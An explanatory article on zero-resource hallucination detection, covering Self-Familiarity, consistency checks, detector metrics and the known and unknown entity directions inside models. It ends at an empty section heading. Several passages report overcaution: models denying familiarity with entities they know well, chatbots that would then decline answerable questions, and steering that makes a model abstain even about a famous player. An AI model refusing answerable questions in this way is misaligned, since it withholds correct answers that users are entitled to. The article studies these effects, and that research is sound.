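# Catching Hallucinations with a Language Model's Own Knowledge: Familiarity and Consistency Checks

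## What does it mean to check a model's facts using only the model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by predicting one word after another, and the answers read well whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false, or that has no basis in fact, a hallucination. A family of methods, most of them from 2023 and 2024, tries to catch hallucinations using only the model, instead of looking the statements up. Some estimate how familiar the model is with the subject of a question. Others ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers.

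### How a model comes to invent a fact

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, start from the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and asks the model for a new set. After "all", the likeliest word is "the". Drawing words in this way is called sampling, and it is the main reason why one question can get different answers on different occasions. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

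A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. The model computes a raw score z for every token v, and the program divides each score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

At T = 1, the model samples tokens with the probabilities it learned. As T approaches 0, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. If the four words above were the whole vocabulary, their probabilities would be 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 at a temperature of 2. Temperature changes how widely the samples vary but keeps the tokens in the same order of likelihood, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out that it does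 not change the model's knowledge.

Repeating a question at temperature 0 therefore yields nearly identical answers, and their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. The answers may still differ because sampling is not the only source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also lists which requests a server processes together, low-level numerical routines and changes of model version.

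This procedure keeps producing text even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) contrasts two openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model can put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many words. The program still draws one of them, and the sentence is just as grammatical.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model had learned what a date looks like without learning which one is Kalai's birthday.

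Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Suppose someone used the model's own probabilities to sort plausible statements into valid and false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output must be at least roughly twice its error rate on that sorting task. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the sorting fails when the training text doesn't give the date. A related bound applies to facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict text badly.

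Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score.

### Missing knowledge and other errors

The word "hallucination" covers more than invented facts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate errors about the world from errors of faithfulness, in which the output departs from the user's instructions, a supplied text or its own logic. A summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article says the regulator approved it, departs from the supplied text. A model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 has made a reasoning error. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, instead distinguish knowledge-based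 from logic-based hallucinations. The terms are not settled, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between such schemes as a sign of this.

A model that is better than another at answering from memory can be worse at keeping to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored models separately on the two abilities. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% and 69.9%. A check on what a model knows would address only the weakness in answering from memory.

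A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its trained weights without looking anything up. But a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the passage that leads up to it in the article. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so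 the 95–98% figure probably overstates how much the models encode about obscure subjects, but this less easily explains the gap between storing and recalling.

A wrong answer can thus come from ignorance or in spite of knowledge. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argued for this distinction in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether it corresponds to anything inside the model. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of three small models during generation, a technique called steering, which should help only if the model already holds the right answer. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model could answer when asked plainly, but the improvement stayed under 8% on questions that it consistently failed. Familiarity checks are much better suited to catching errors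 that come from ignorance than errors about things the model knows.

### Outside facts and access to the model

Two distinctions often blur in this literature, perhaps because SelfCheckGPT, an early and much-used method, has both "zero-resource" and "black-box" in its title.

A zero-resource check uses no external facts, whether from a database, a reference text or the internet. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of the model the checker can access. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), black-box methods use only the text that the model produces, grey-box methods also use its token probabilities, and white-box methods use its internal activations.

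A method can be zero-resource or black-box without being both. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) introduced Self-Familiarity, which is zero-resource and grey-box because it consults no outside source but needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. A program that runs each sentence of a chatbot's finished answer through a search engine is black-box but not zero-resource. Some methods are harder to categorize, such as a classifier that reads a model's activations. It may look nothing up when it runs, but somebody had to label true and false statements to train it.

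The labels also vary between papers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call token-probability methods "white-box". In practice, what matters is the access a provider gives, and many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had this problem with GPT-4 and built a second version of their method that needs only text, so one method can exist at two access levels.

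### Two assumptions

Familiarity checks assume that a model tends to make up facts when a prompt involves something unfamiliar to it. Consistency checks assume that made-up answers vary from sample to sample, while answers drawn from the model's knowledge do not.

The flat distribution after "John Smith is a" connects the two. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, the chance that three draws agree is about 1 in 133,000. If it puts 0.95 on one date, all three draws will land on that date about 86% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for scattered answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring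 one.

Both assumptions can fail. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from those they claim to catch. *HACK* documents confident wrong answers even where the model was capable of the right one. Answers can also vary when the model isn't missing any fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3, even though the word was in the question. A consistency check might well have flagged those answers, though unfamiliarity didn't cause the errors.

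### When to check, and why not simply look it up

A familiarity check can run before the model writes anything. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who mentioned Skytrofa, a growth-hormone drug, to GPT-3.5, which confidently described it as a treatment for a rare lung disease. A check on the drug's name could have stopped the answer. They argue that checking afterwards catches one bad response but doesn't prevent a different one next time. The scores from checking afterwards also depend on the style of the response, since a yes-or-no question gets a much shorter reply than an open one.

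Checking a model's familiarity with a subject before it answers is imprecise, because the model may be thoroughly familiar with Messi and still invent the score of a match he played in. A check made after the answer can identify which sentence is wrong, but the model has to write the answer first, and usually several more for comparison.

Luo and colleagues give tight budgets and lack of outside access as reasons to forgo retrieval. Lack of access is the better reason, because a search may well be cheaper than checking a model against itself. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the paper of the same name, estimates that its check takes around ten times the computation of a plain answer. Another good reason is that references have limited coverage. As Manakul and colleagues note, a database can settle only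 the facts it has information about. A search for a person with no encyclopedia entry may return nothing useful, or something wrong, but inconsistent answers from the model would still show that it was guessing.

A self-check can flag an answer as doubtful, such as a date for Kalai's birthday, but cannot correct it. It also cannot detect that a fact has changed since training if the model keeps giving the same outdated answer.

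### Scoring a detector

Most of these methods give each answer a risk score and flag answers that score above a threshold, which someone must choose. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags.

Suppose a detector scores seven answers. The two wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.6, and the five right ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags three answers, two of them wrong, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lifts precision to 1 and cuts recall to 1/2.

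Two measures summarise the detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one. The detector orders nine of the ten such pairs here correctly, missing only the pair where the wrong answer scores 0.6 and the right one 0.7, so its AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve is usually computed by lowering the threshold past each wrong answer in turn and averaging the precision at those points. Here the precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the area is 0.83.

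Now let right answers become ten times as common, with the same spread of scores.

| | 2 wrong, 5 right | 2 wrong, 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at threshold 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Recall at threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The detector has not changed, but ten right answers now score 0.7, above the second wrong answer, which lowers both precision and the area under the precision-recall curve. On a large test set, a detector that scores at random gets an area equal to the share of the class it is looking for, so a reported area is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

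The raw score can be misleading because it depends on how many sentences are false. In a baseline by Manakul and colleagues that used GPT-3's token probabilities, the area under the precision-recall curve (out of 100) was 83.21 for finding false sentences and 53.97 for finding true ones. But 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences contained errors, so random scoring would get 72.96 and 27.04. The baseline therefore beat chance by about 10 points for false sentences and 27 for true ones.

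AUROC avoids this problem, which makes it convenient for comparing results across datasets. But it can be high even when most alarms are false. In the right-hand column of the table, AUROC is 0.90, yet ten of the twelve alarms are false.

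## How does Self-Familiarity decide that a model does not know a concept?

Luo and colleagues designed Self-Familiarity to stop answers like the one about Skytrofa before the model writes them. The model explains a concept, a program blanks out the concept's name, and the model tries to guess the name from the explanation, which Luo and colleagues compare to charades. If the model knows the concept, its explanation should contain enough specific detail to lead back to the name, which should be much harder to recover from a made-up explanation. The remaining steps find the concepts in a question and combine their scores into one number.

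### Finding the concepts

Self-Familiarity scores concepts one at a time so that the wording of a question doesn't affect the result. "Can sound travel in a vacuum?" and an instruction to judge the statement "Sound can travel in a vacuum" require the same knowledge but get different replies. The first step is to extract the named entities, which are the names of particular things such as drugs, laws or battles. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 did this with a prompt that gave the subject area and excluded ordinary nouns.

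Extraction tends to split long names, so "2023 United States debt-ceiling crisis" might come back as "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis". A program puts the fragments in the order they appear in the question and joins two neighbours whenever the joined string also appears there. It then drops common words such as "year" and "age", identifying them with a list of the 10,000 most frequent words in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary.

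### Recovering the name

Luo and colleagues illustrate the next steps with the question "What is the purpose of Operation Overload in World War II?" The operation seems to be invented, and its name differs by one letter from Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy. The method asks the model to explain "Operation Overload" in one short paragraph. The model picks the most likely token at each step, up to 200 tokens. In the illustration, it writes that Operation Overload is part of the German blitzkrieg attack.

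A program then masks the name, since otherwise the model could simply copy it. With c_i for the concept and P_E for the explanation prompt, the two steps are:

R_i = Greedy(P_E, c_i)

R_i* = Mask(R_i, c_i)

Next, the model gets the masked text and a prompt, P_I, that asks what the text is related to. A free reply would be hard to score. A model that knows Pepsi might reply "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor", which is correct but doesn't contain the name. The method therefore uses constrained beam search. Ordinary beam search builds many candidate replies side by side, token by token, and keeps the most probable ones. The constrained version accepts only replies that contain a required string, in this case the concept's name. The search keeps 30 candidates of up to 15 tokens each, and the familiarity score is the probability score of the best one:

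s_i = max_j P(reply_j | P_I, R_i*), where every reply_j contains c_i

For Operation Overload, the illustration shows three candidates with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the concept gets the highest of these. The best candidate reads "blitzkrieg attack during world war II is Operation overload", which is clumsy because the search had to include a name that the text didn't lead to.

These scores are easy to misread because they cover the whole reply, not just the name. In one published example, "ink wash painting" scores 0.9603 with a reply of nearly twenty words. A product of that many token probabilities would rarely be that high, so the score is probably an average per token, though the formula doesn't specify this. If so, for a 15-token reply, a score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of about 0.54 for the whole reply, and a score of 0.61 to about 0.0006. A middling score may therefore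 mean that the model gave the name a very low probability.

### One score for the whole question

When a question contains several concepts, the method gives more weight to the rarer ones. It looks up how common each word is in Wiktionary and computes a frequency score for the concept:

f_i = Π_j exp(−p_ij / H)

Here p_ij is the frequency rank of the concept's j-th word and H is 100. The 50th most common word contributes exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the 500th contributes exp(−5), or 0.007. Capitalised words and words missing from the list get the last rank. The method then sorts the concepts from rarest to most common and takes a weighted average of their familiarity scores:

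s = Σ_i r^(−θ_i) s_i / Σ_i r^(−θ_i)

θ_i is the concept's position in that order. Luo and colleagues set the ratio r to 2, so each concept gets half the weight of the one before it. Suppose a question contains three concepts with familiarity scores of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9, rarest first. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the combined score is

s = (0.025 + 0.15 + 0.1125) / 0.875 ≈ 0.33

If s falls below a threshold h, the system withholds the answer.

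The combined score of 0.33 is more than six times the score of the concept that the model doesn't know. Whether it is high enough for the model to answer depends on the threshold h, which differs between models. To set h, Luo and colleagues took 192 concepts from popular Wikipedia pages, assumed that every model knew them, and scored questions about them. They resampled these scores to get a 95% interval for the threshold and used its midpoint. For Vicuna-13b, which they tested, the threshold was above 0.681, so a score of 0.33 would still stop the model from answering. But unfamiliar concepts don't always score as low as 0.05. If one concept scores 0.61 and two others score 0.96, the average is 0.76, which might well exceed the threshold.

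The rarity formula can also put the weight on the wrong concept. Since every capitalised word gets the last rank, a name with more capitalised words counts as rarer. If "World War II" had also passed extraction and filtering in the Overload question, its three capitalised words would have placed it ahead of "Operation Overload", which has two, and it would have received two-thirds of the weight despite being famous.

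### What a low score is good for

The system's simplest response to a low score is to withhold an answer, but because each concept has its own score, it can also look up the concept that scored low. Luo and colleagues show this with Beyfortus, a drug that protects infants from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). When they asked Vicuna-13b what the recently approved Beyfortus was for, its answer was that the US drug regulator had approved it for type 2 diabetes.

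With the check in place, the model first had to explain the name "Beyfortus". It described the name as a hypothetical term made from "beyond" and "fortune". When asked to recover the name from the masked explanation, it produced "beyondwealth", and the best reply containing "Beyfortus" scored 0.681. Because this score was below the threshold, the system searched the web for the drug and gave the model the regulator's announcement. The model then answered correctly.

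Once the system runs a search, it is no longer zero-resource as a whole, although the check still is. The example also shows a weakness in the masking. The program removed "Beyfortus" but left "beyond" and "fortune", which hint at the spelling. The score was still 0.681, even though the explanation described the term as hypothetical, a very clear sign that the model did not know it.

### The Concept-7 test

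To test the method, Luo and colleagues built a dataset called Concept-7, named for its seven fields: medicine, finance, music, art, law, physics and history. It has 180 test concepts, of which 106 are real. The researchers made up the other 74 by altering real ones. GPT-3.5 wrote two open questions and one yes-or-no question about each concept. The researchers then removed questions that didn't mention their concept, which left 515.

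Invented concepts counted as unfamiliar to every model. For real concepts, GPT-4 compared each model's explanation with a reference explanation and graded it from 1 to 9. A concept counted as familiar if the grade was above 5 and unfamiliar if it was below 5, and a person decided the cases at exactly 5. Every question about an unfamiliar concept counted as "hallucinatory".

The baselines were existing methods adapted to the task. Some, such as perplexity, used the token probabilities of the model's answer. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a low probability to its own text. Other baselines sampled ten answers and measured how similar they were, and others asked the model whether it knew the concept. The first version of the paper, from 2023, covered four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.918 to 0.927 for Self-Familiarity, against 0.701 to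 0.872 for the best baseline on each model. The version published at EMNLP in 2024 added Llama-2-13b and changed the baselines slightly. It also reports a second test, in which every method received only the concept's name and field instead of a question.

| Model | Self-Familiarity, full question | Best baseline, full question | Self-Familiarity, name only | Best baseline, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
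| Vicuna-13b | 0.927 | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.920 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.853 |
| Falcon-7b | 0.926 | 0.697 | 0.968 | 0.863 |
| MPT-7b | 0.921 | 0.736 | 0.935 | 0.833 |
| Alpaca-7b | 0.918 | 0.701 | 0.905 | 0.876 |

Self-Familiarity has the highest AUROC in every row, and its scores vary much less across models than the baselines' scores do. Its average lead is 0.14 with full questions and 0.07 with names alone, and on Alpaca-7b the lead falls from 0.217 to 0.029. So about half of the advantage seems to come from isolating the concept, which would also help other methods, and the rest from the guessing game.

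The extra steps around the guessing game made little difference. On Vicuna-13b, AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.918 without merging fragments, to 0.923 without filtering out common words, and to 0.926 when concepts were ranked by their order in the question instead of by rarity. With 515 questions about 180 concepts, differences of a few thousandths are probably due to chance. Using only the lowest concept score, which would stop familiar concepts from offsetting an unfamiliar one, reduced AUROC to 0.902. Using only the rarest concept's score gave 0.921.

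That result is only weak evidence for averaging. GPT-3.5 was instructed not to bring in a second concept when it generated the questions, so Concept-7 contains few of the mixed questions for which the choice between averaging and taking the minimum matters most. In a dataset of mostly single-concept questions, taking the minimum might do worse just because the extractor sometimes returns a stray fragment with a low score.

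Luo and colleagues also had crowd workers grade Vicuna-13b's explanations, with three people per concept. On these labels, Self-Familiarity had an AUROC of 0.892, and the best baseline, perplexity, had 0.847. But a baseline that compares the meanings of sampled answers had a higher correlation with the grades, 0.543 against 0.526 for Self-Familiarity. Correlation measures how closely a method's scores follow the grades themselves, not just the split into familiar and unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues nevertheless called their method's performance "superior" on all metrics in the first version, and changed this to "outstanding" in the published one. With GPT-4's labels, the same baseline also had the higher correlation on Llama-2-13b, 0.636 against 0.598. Self-Familiarity seems better at separating known from unknown concepts than at estimating how well a model knows them.

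### Unfamiliar concepts and false answers

The bigger problem with Concept-7 is that its labels describe the concept in each question, not the model's answer. Nobody checked whether the models' replies to the 515 questions were false. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly without knowing the subject. It can also decline to answer, or suggest that the user has misspelled something, which *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about non-existent terms, counts as abstention. Conversely, Concept-7 would count a question about Messi as safe even if the model invented the score of a match.

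The labels also give Self-Familiarity an advantage, because GPT-4 graded how well a model explained a concept, and Self-Familiarity computes its score from the model's explanation of the same concept. In the main test, most baselines had only the model's answer to a question, which may contain much less about the concept. This is another reason to trust the name-only comparison more, since the baselines there also used explanations.

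Most of the unfamiliar concepts are invented names. The published accuracies imply that 94 of the 180 concepts were unfamiliar to Vicuna-13b and 111 to MPT-7b, so the 74 invented names make up about four-fifths of the unfamiliar concepts for Vicuna-13b and two-thirds for MPT-7b. Obscure but real subjects, which may appear in a few sentences of a model's training data, are probably harder to classify and more common in practice.

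More recent work tested how well a model's familiarity with an entity predicts whether it answers correctly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, wanted to find questions that a model cannot answer without searching. They had each model write a short factual brief about an entity, then gave the same model web access to check its claims. They measured familiarity as the share of claims that the web check supported. On 300 questions per model, this share predicted correct answers without search with an AUROC of 0.600 for GLM-5.1, 0.620 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.706 for Kimi-K3.

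These figures are far below 0.92, even though this measure of familiarity used outside evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to familiarity checks, because Liu and colleagues used multi-step puzzles and measured familiarity only with each puzzle's starting entity. A question about the entity itself should be easier to predict. Even so, the Concept-7 results don't measure the chance of catching a false answer.

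### Can a false explanation lead back to the name?

The guessing game tests whether a model can explain a concept from its name and then recover the name from that explanation. It doesn't check whether the explanation is true, so the method works to the extent that false explanations don't lead the model back to the original name.

Luo and colleagues tested a model on the "Nahel Merzouk protests", which took place in France in 2023 after a police officer killed a 17-year-old. The model instead described demonstrations in Morocco in 2017, set off by the death of a fishmonger who was crushed in a rubbish truck while trying to recover confiscated fish. This explanation is coherent and roughly matches real protests in Morocco's Rif region, but those protests have a different name, so the model is unlikely to produce "Nahel Merzouk" from the masked text. The concept scored 0.6075, compared with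 0.9603 for ink wash painting, which the model explained correctly.

An explanation made up from the concept's name is harder to detect. Many names describe what they refer to, so a model can write a plausible paragraph about a law or painting technique it doesn't know by elaborating on the words in the name. Masking removes the name, but synonyms and related words can remain, as "beyond" and "fortune" did for Beyfortus. The model might then easily recover the name from the paragraph without knowing the concept.

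A false belief that the model learned in training could be even harder to catch, because the name and the false description may be linked in both directions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle errors caused by false beliefs or faulty reasoning. They still tested it on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Extracting entities worked poorly there, so they let the model answer and then asked it which question the answer belonged to. This version beat the baselines, but no method got much above an AUROC of 0.65. It also lost the main advantage of Self-Familiarity, which is that the check happens before the model answers.

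A closely related method, *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), provides direct evidence that a false answer can still lead back to the original question. A model answers a question, then the same model or others reconstruct the question from the answer, five times each. A separate program turns the original and reconstructed questions into vectors and measures their similarity, with low similarity counting as a sign of hallucination. The researchers observed cases in which a model invented an answer and then recovered the original question from it, which they call "hallucinating back and forth".

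Using several models helped with this, presumably because they don't all share the same false association. When Llama-2-7B listed the casts of films, 87% of its answers were wrong by the researchers' standard. Reconstructing the questions with the same model detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.823, and using a group of three models raised this to 0.874. For GPT-3's answers on the same task, the group scored about the same as GPT-3 alone (0.818 and 0.817, respectively).

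Yehuda and colleagues describe two other failures that should apply to Self-Familiarity. The first occurs when an answer is mostly true, such as a real cast list with one invented actor. The question is still easy to recover from the answer, so the error goes undetected. The second occurs when a true answer fits many questions. A correct but general explanation of a minor footballer might describe thousands of players, so the model would get a low score for someone it knows.

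These problems are hard to avoid without outside facts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined several detectors that use only a model's own output or probabilities, including perplexity and entropy. Their scores were more closely related to whether an answer stayed the same under different prompts than to whether it was correct. Self-Familiarity wasn't among them, but it also tests consistency, by checking whether the model can recover a concept's name from its own explanation.

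### How much access the method needs

Self-Familiarity is zero-resource, but it depends on outside tools and data. GPT-3.5, a far more capable model than most of those tested, extracted the concepts. Wiktionary supplied the word ranks, and Wikipedia's popular pages supplied the concepts for setting the threshold. None of these would give the model information about Beyfortus. But a small model running on its own would need its own extractor, and the Concept-7 results don't show how well the method would work with a weaker one.

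Self-Familiarity needs the model's token probabilities and, for its constrained beam search, control over how the model generates text, so it is not a black-box method. Luo and colleagues therefore left out models available only through a provider's interface. They could not have run the check on GPT-3.5, the model in their own Skytrofa example.

A version that needs only the model's text output seems possible. A program could ask the model ten times to name the masked concept and count how often it gives the right name, though the program would have to handle replies like "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor". The researchers have already tested a different text-only method. They gave each model only a name, sampled ten explanations and measured their similarity with a separate program, and got an AUROC between 0.802 and 0.920.

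Token use is not the main obstacle for either method. The researchers estimate that Self-Familiarity takes at most 650 tokens per concept: 200 for the explanation and 15 for each of the 30 candidate replies. Sampling ten answers takes up to 2,000 tokens, so a question with four concepts could take more with Self-Familiarity, up to 2,600.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Self-Familiarity or a text-only adaptation of it, so the main results rest on one group's dataset and five models that are now well out of date. Larger models know more of the real concepts, and they may also write more convincing explanations of the ones they don't know. It is unclear which effect would matter more.

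### Simply asking the model

Luo and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline, which asks the model whether it knows a concept and uses the probability of a "yes" to estimate familiarity. It uses about 15 tokens. When the question contained a single concept, the AUROC was 0.902 on Vicuna-13b and 0.853 on Llama-2-13b, but only 0.564 on Falcon-7b. When they instead asked whether the model knew all the concepts in a full question, Llama-2-13b's AUROC dropped to 0.322. This is worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident about questions with unfamiliar concepts.

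Other early results were also poor. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, asked Llama-2-7B whether it could respond accurately to a range of tasks. It was badly overconfident, answering yes for 99% of the tasks it could do but also for many it couldn't. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probability of "yes" on trivia questions with whether the answers were right. Across three models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68. Combining the signal from many layers raised the range to between 0.65 and 0.72, but made the method white-box.

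By 2026 the typical error seems to have switched to denying familiarity with entities that the model knows. Liu and colleagues asked three current models whether they were familiar with each entity, and compared the replies with their own evidence-based measure of what the models knew. The models answered no for 95–97% of the entities they knew poorly, but also for 18–28% of those they knew well. Liu and colleagues don't regard the replies as a precise measure of knowledge, but found them good enough to filter entities when generating training questions. A false "no" does little harm there, since it only removes a candidate. But a chatbot that declined whenever the model answered no would refuse to discuss some subjects that the model knows.

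A model's "no" would be a crude reason to decline a question even if it were accurate. Kimi-K3 correctly answered 57% of the puzzles that started from an entity it had called unfamiliar, and 84% of the others. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 36% and 44%. If GLM-5.1 had declined every puzzle that started from an entity it called unfamiliar, it would have withheld many right answers, and most of the answers it still gave would have been wrong.

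It is also doubtful whether such replies draw on the model's own knowledge. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models on 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They counted an entity as recognised only if the model could state a specific true fact about it that was neither in the prompt nor guessable. When models also reported how familiar they were with an entity, their answers followed how well known it was in general rather than whether that model could recall anything about it.

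Fame is still a useful guide, because models mostly recognize the same entities. In Li and Shi's data, the choice of entity explained 56% of the variation in recognition and the choice of model only 9%. A self-report based on fame should be right about most famous people and most invented names, and do worst with moderately known subjects, where models differ. The guessing game has the advantage of making the model produce something specific about the concept instead of a bare yes or no, but no one seems to have compared the two methods on current models.

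Research on checks that run before the model answers has turned to signals inside the model, some of which may indicate whether it recognises an entity. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains a classifier on internal activations to predict how often a model will be wrong if it answers the same question many times. Its training labels come from the error rate among sampled answers, so they reflect the model's actual errors, unlike the labels in Concept-7.

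## Do models recognise entities internally, and does this decide whether they answer?

Self-Familiarity judges what a model knows about a name from the text the model writes about it. Other researchers have looked for familiarity in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. This white-box work requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used to check a chatbot that people can reach only through a provider's interface. But it can show whether the model processes familiar names differently from unfamiliar ones, which any familiarity check depends on.

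### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, finish sentences about each one, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can get attributes right by guessing.

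They then analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is inactive on most text, and many are active only where the text involves some recognisable concept. In symbols,

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j(x) d_j

where x is the list of activations, d_j is the j-th direction, a_j(x) is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant.

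The researchers measured each direction's activation at the last token of an entity's name. They then subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated the direction from the share of known entities that did. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each direction by its lowest score, so a direction that responded only to famous athletes would rank low. They reversed the subtraction to find directions that responded to unknown entities.

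The best directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Examples like these suggest that the directions may only register unlikely spellings or word combinations. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the strength of each direction and the probability of each token in ordinary web text. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown direction was active on 53% of the titles and the known direction on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The unknown direction was active more often than the known one, as expected, but a check that relied on it in Gemma 2 2B would have missed almost half of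 the new songs.

### What happens when researchers change the signal

A direction can correlate with familiarity without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of each model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations:

x_new = x + α d

The experiment measured how often Gemma 2 2B abstained, meaning it declined to answer for lack of knowledge, on 100 questions about unknown entities. (Papers in this area often call this "refusal".) Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. With the unknown direction added, it abstained on almost all of them, for all four types of entity, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

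Adding the known direction made the model abstain slightly less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unsteered model declined to answer, and the steered model made up an answer.

These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known direction didn't reduce abstention at all. The steering was also very strong. For the Gemma models, the added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, so the experiment shows how the direction can change an answer, but not how much it normally contributes. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two directions in Gemma 2 2B and separates the question of whether they can steer answers from the question of whether the model normally uses them.

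Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown direction, and the model abstained far less often. This is better evidence that the model relies on the direction when it abstains in normal use, because the edit removes something from the model instead of adding a large artificial signal.

The directions also seem to affect recall. Attention heads are model components that copy information from one token to another, and some carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown direction reduces their attention even to known names. The model may then have less information about the name when it answers.

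The sparse autoencoders were trained on base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Base models continue text, a task that rarely calls for abstaining. The distinction between known and unknown names therefore seems to arise in pretraining, and later training seems to connect it to abstention.

### A default response that familiar names suppress

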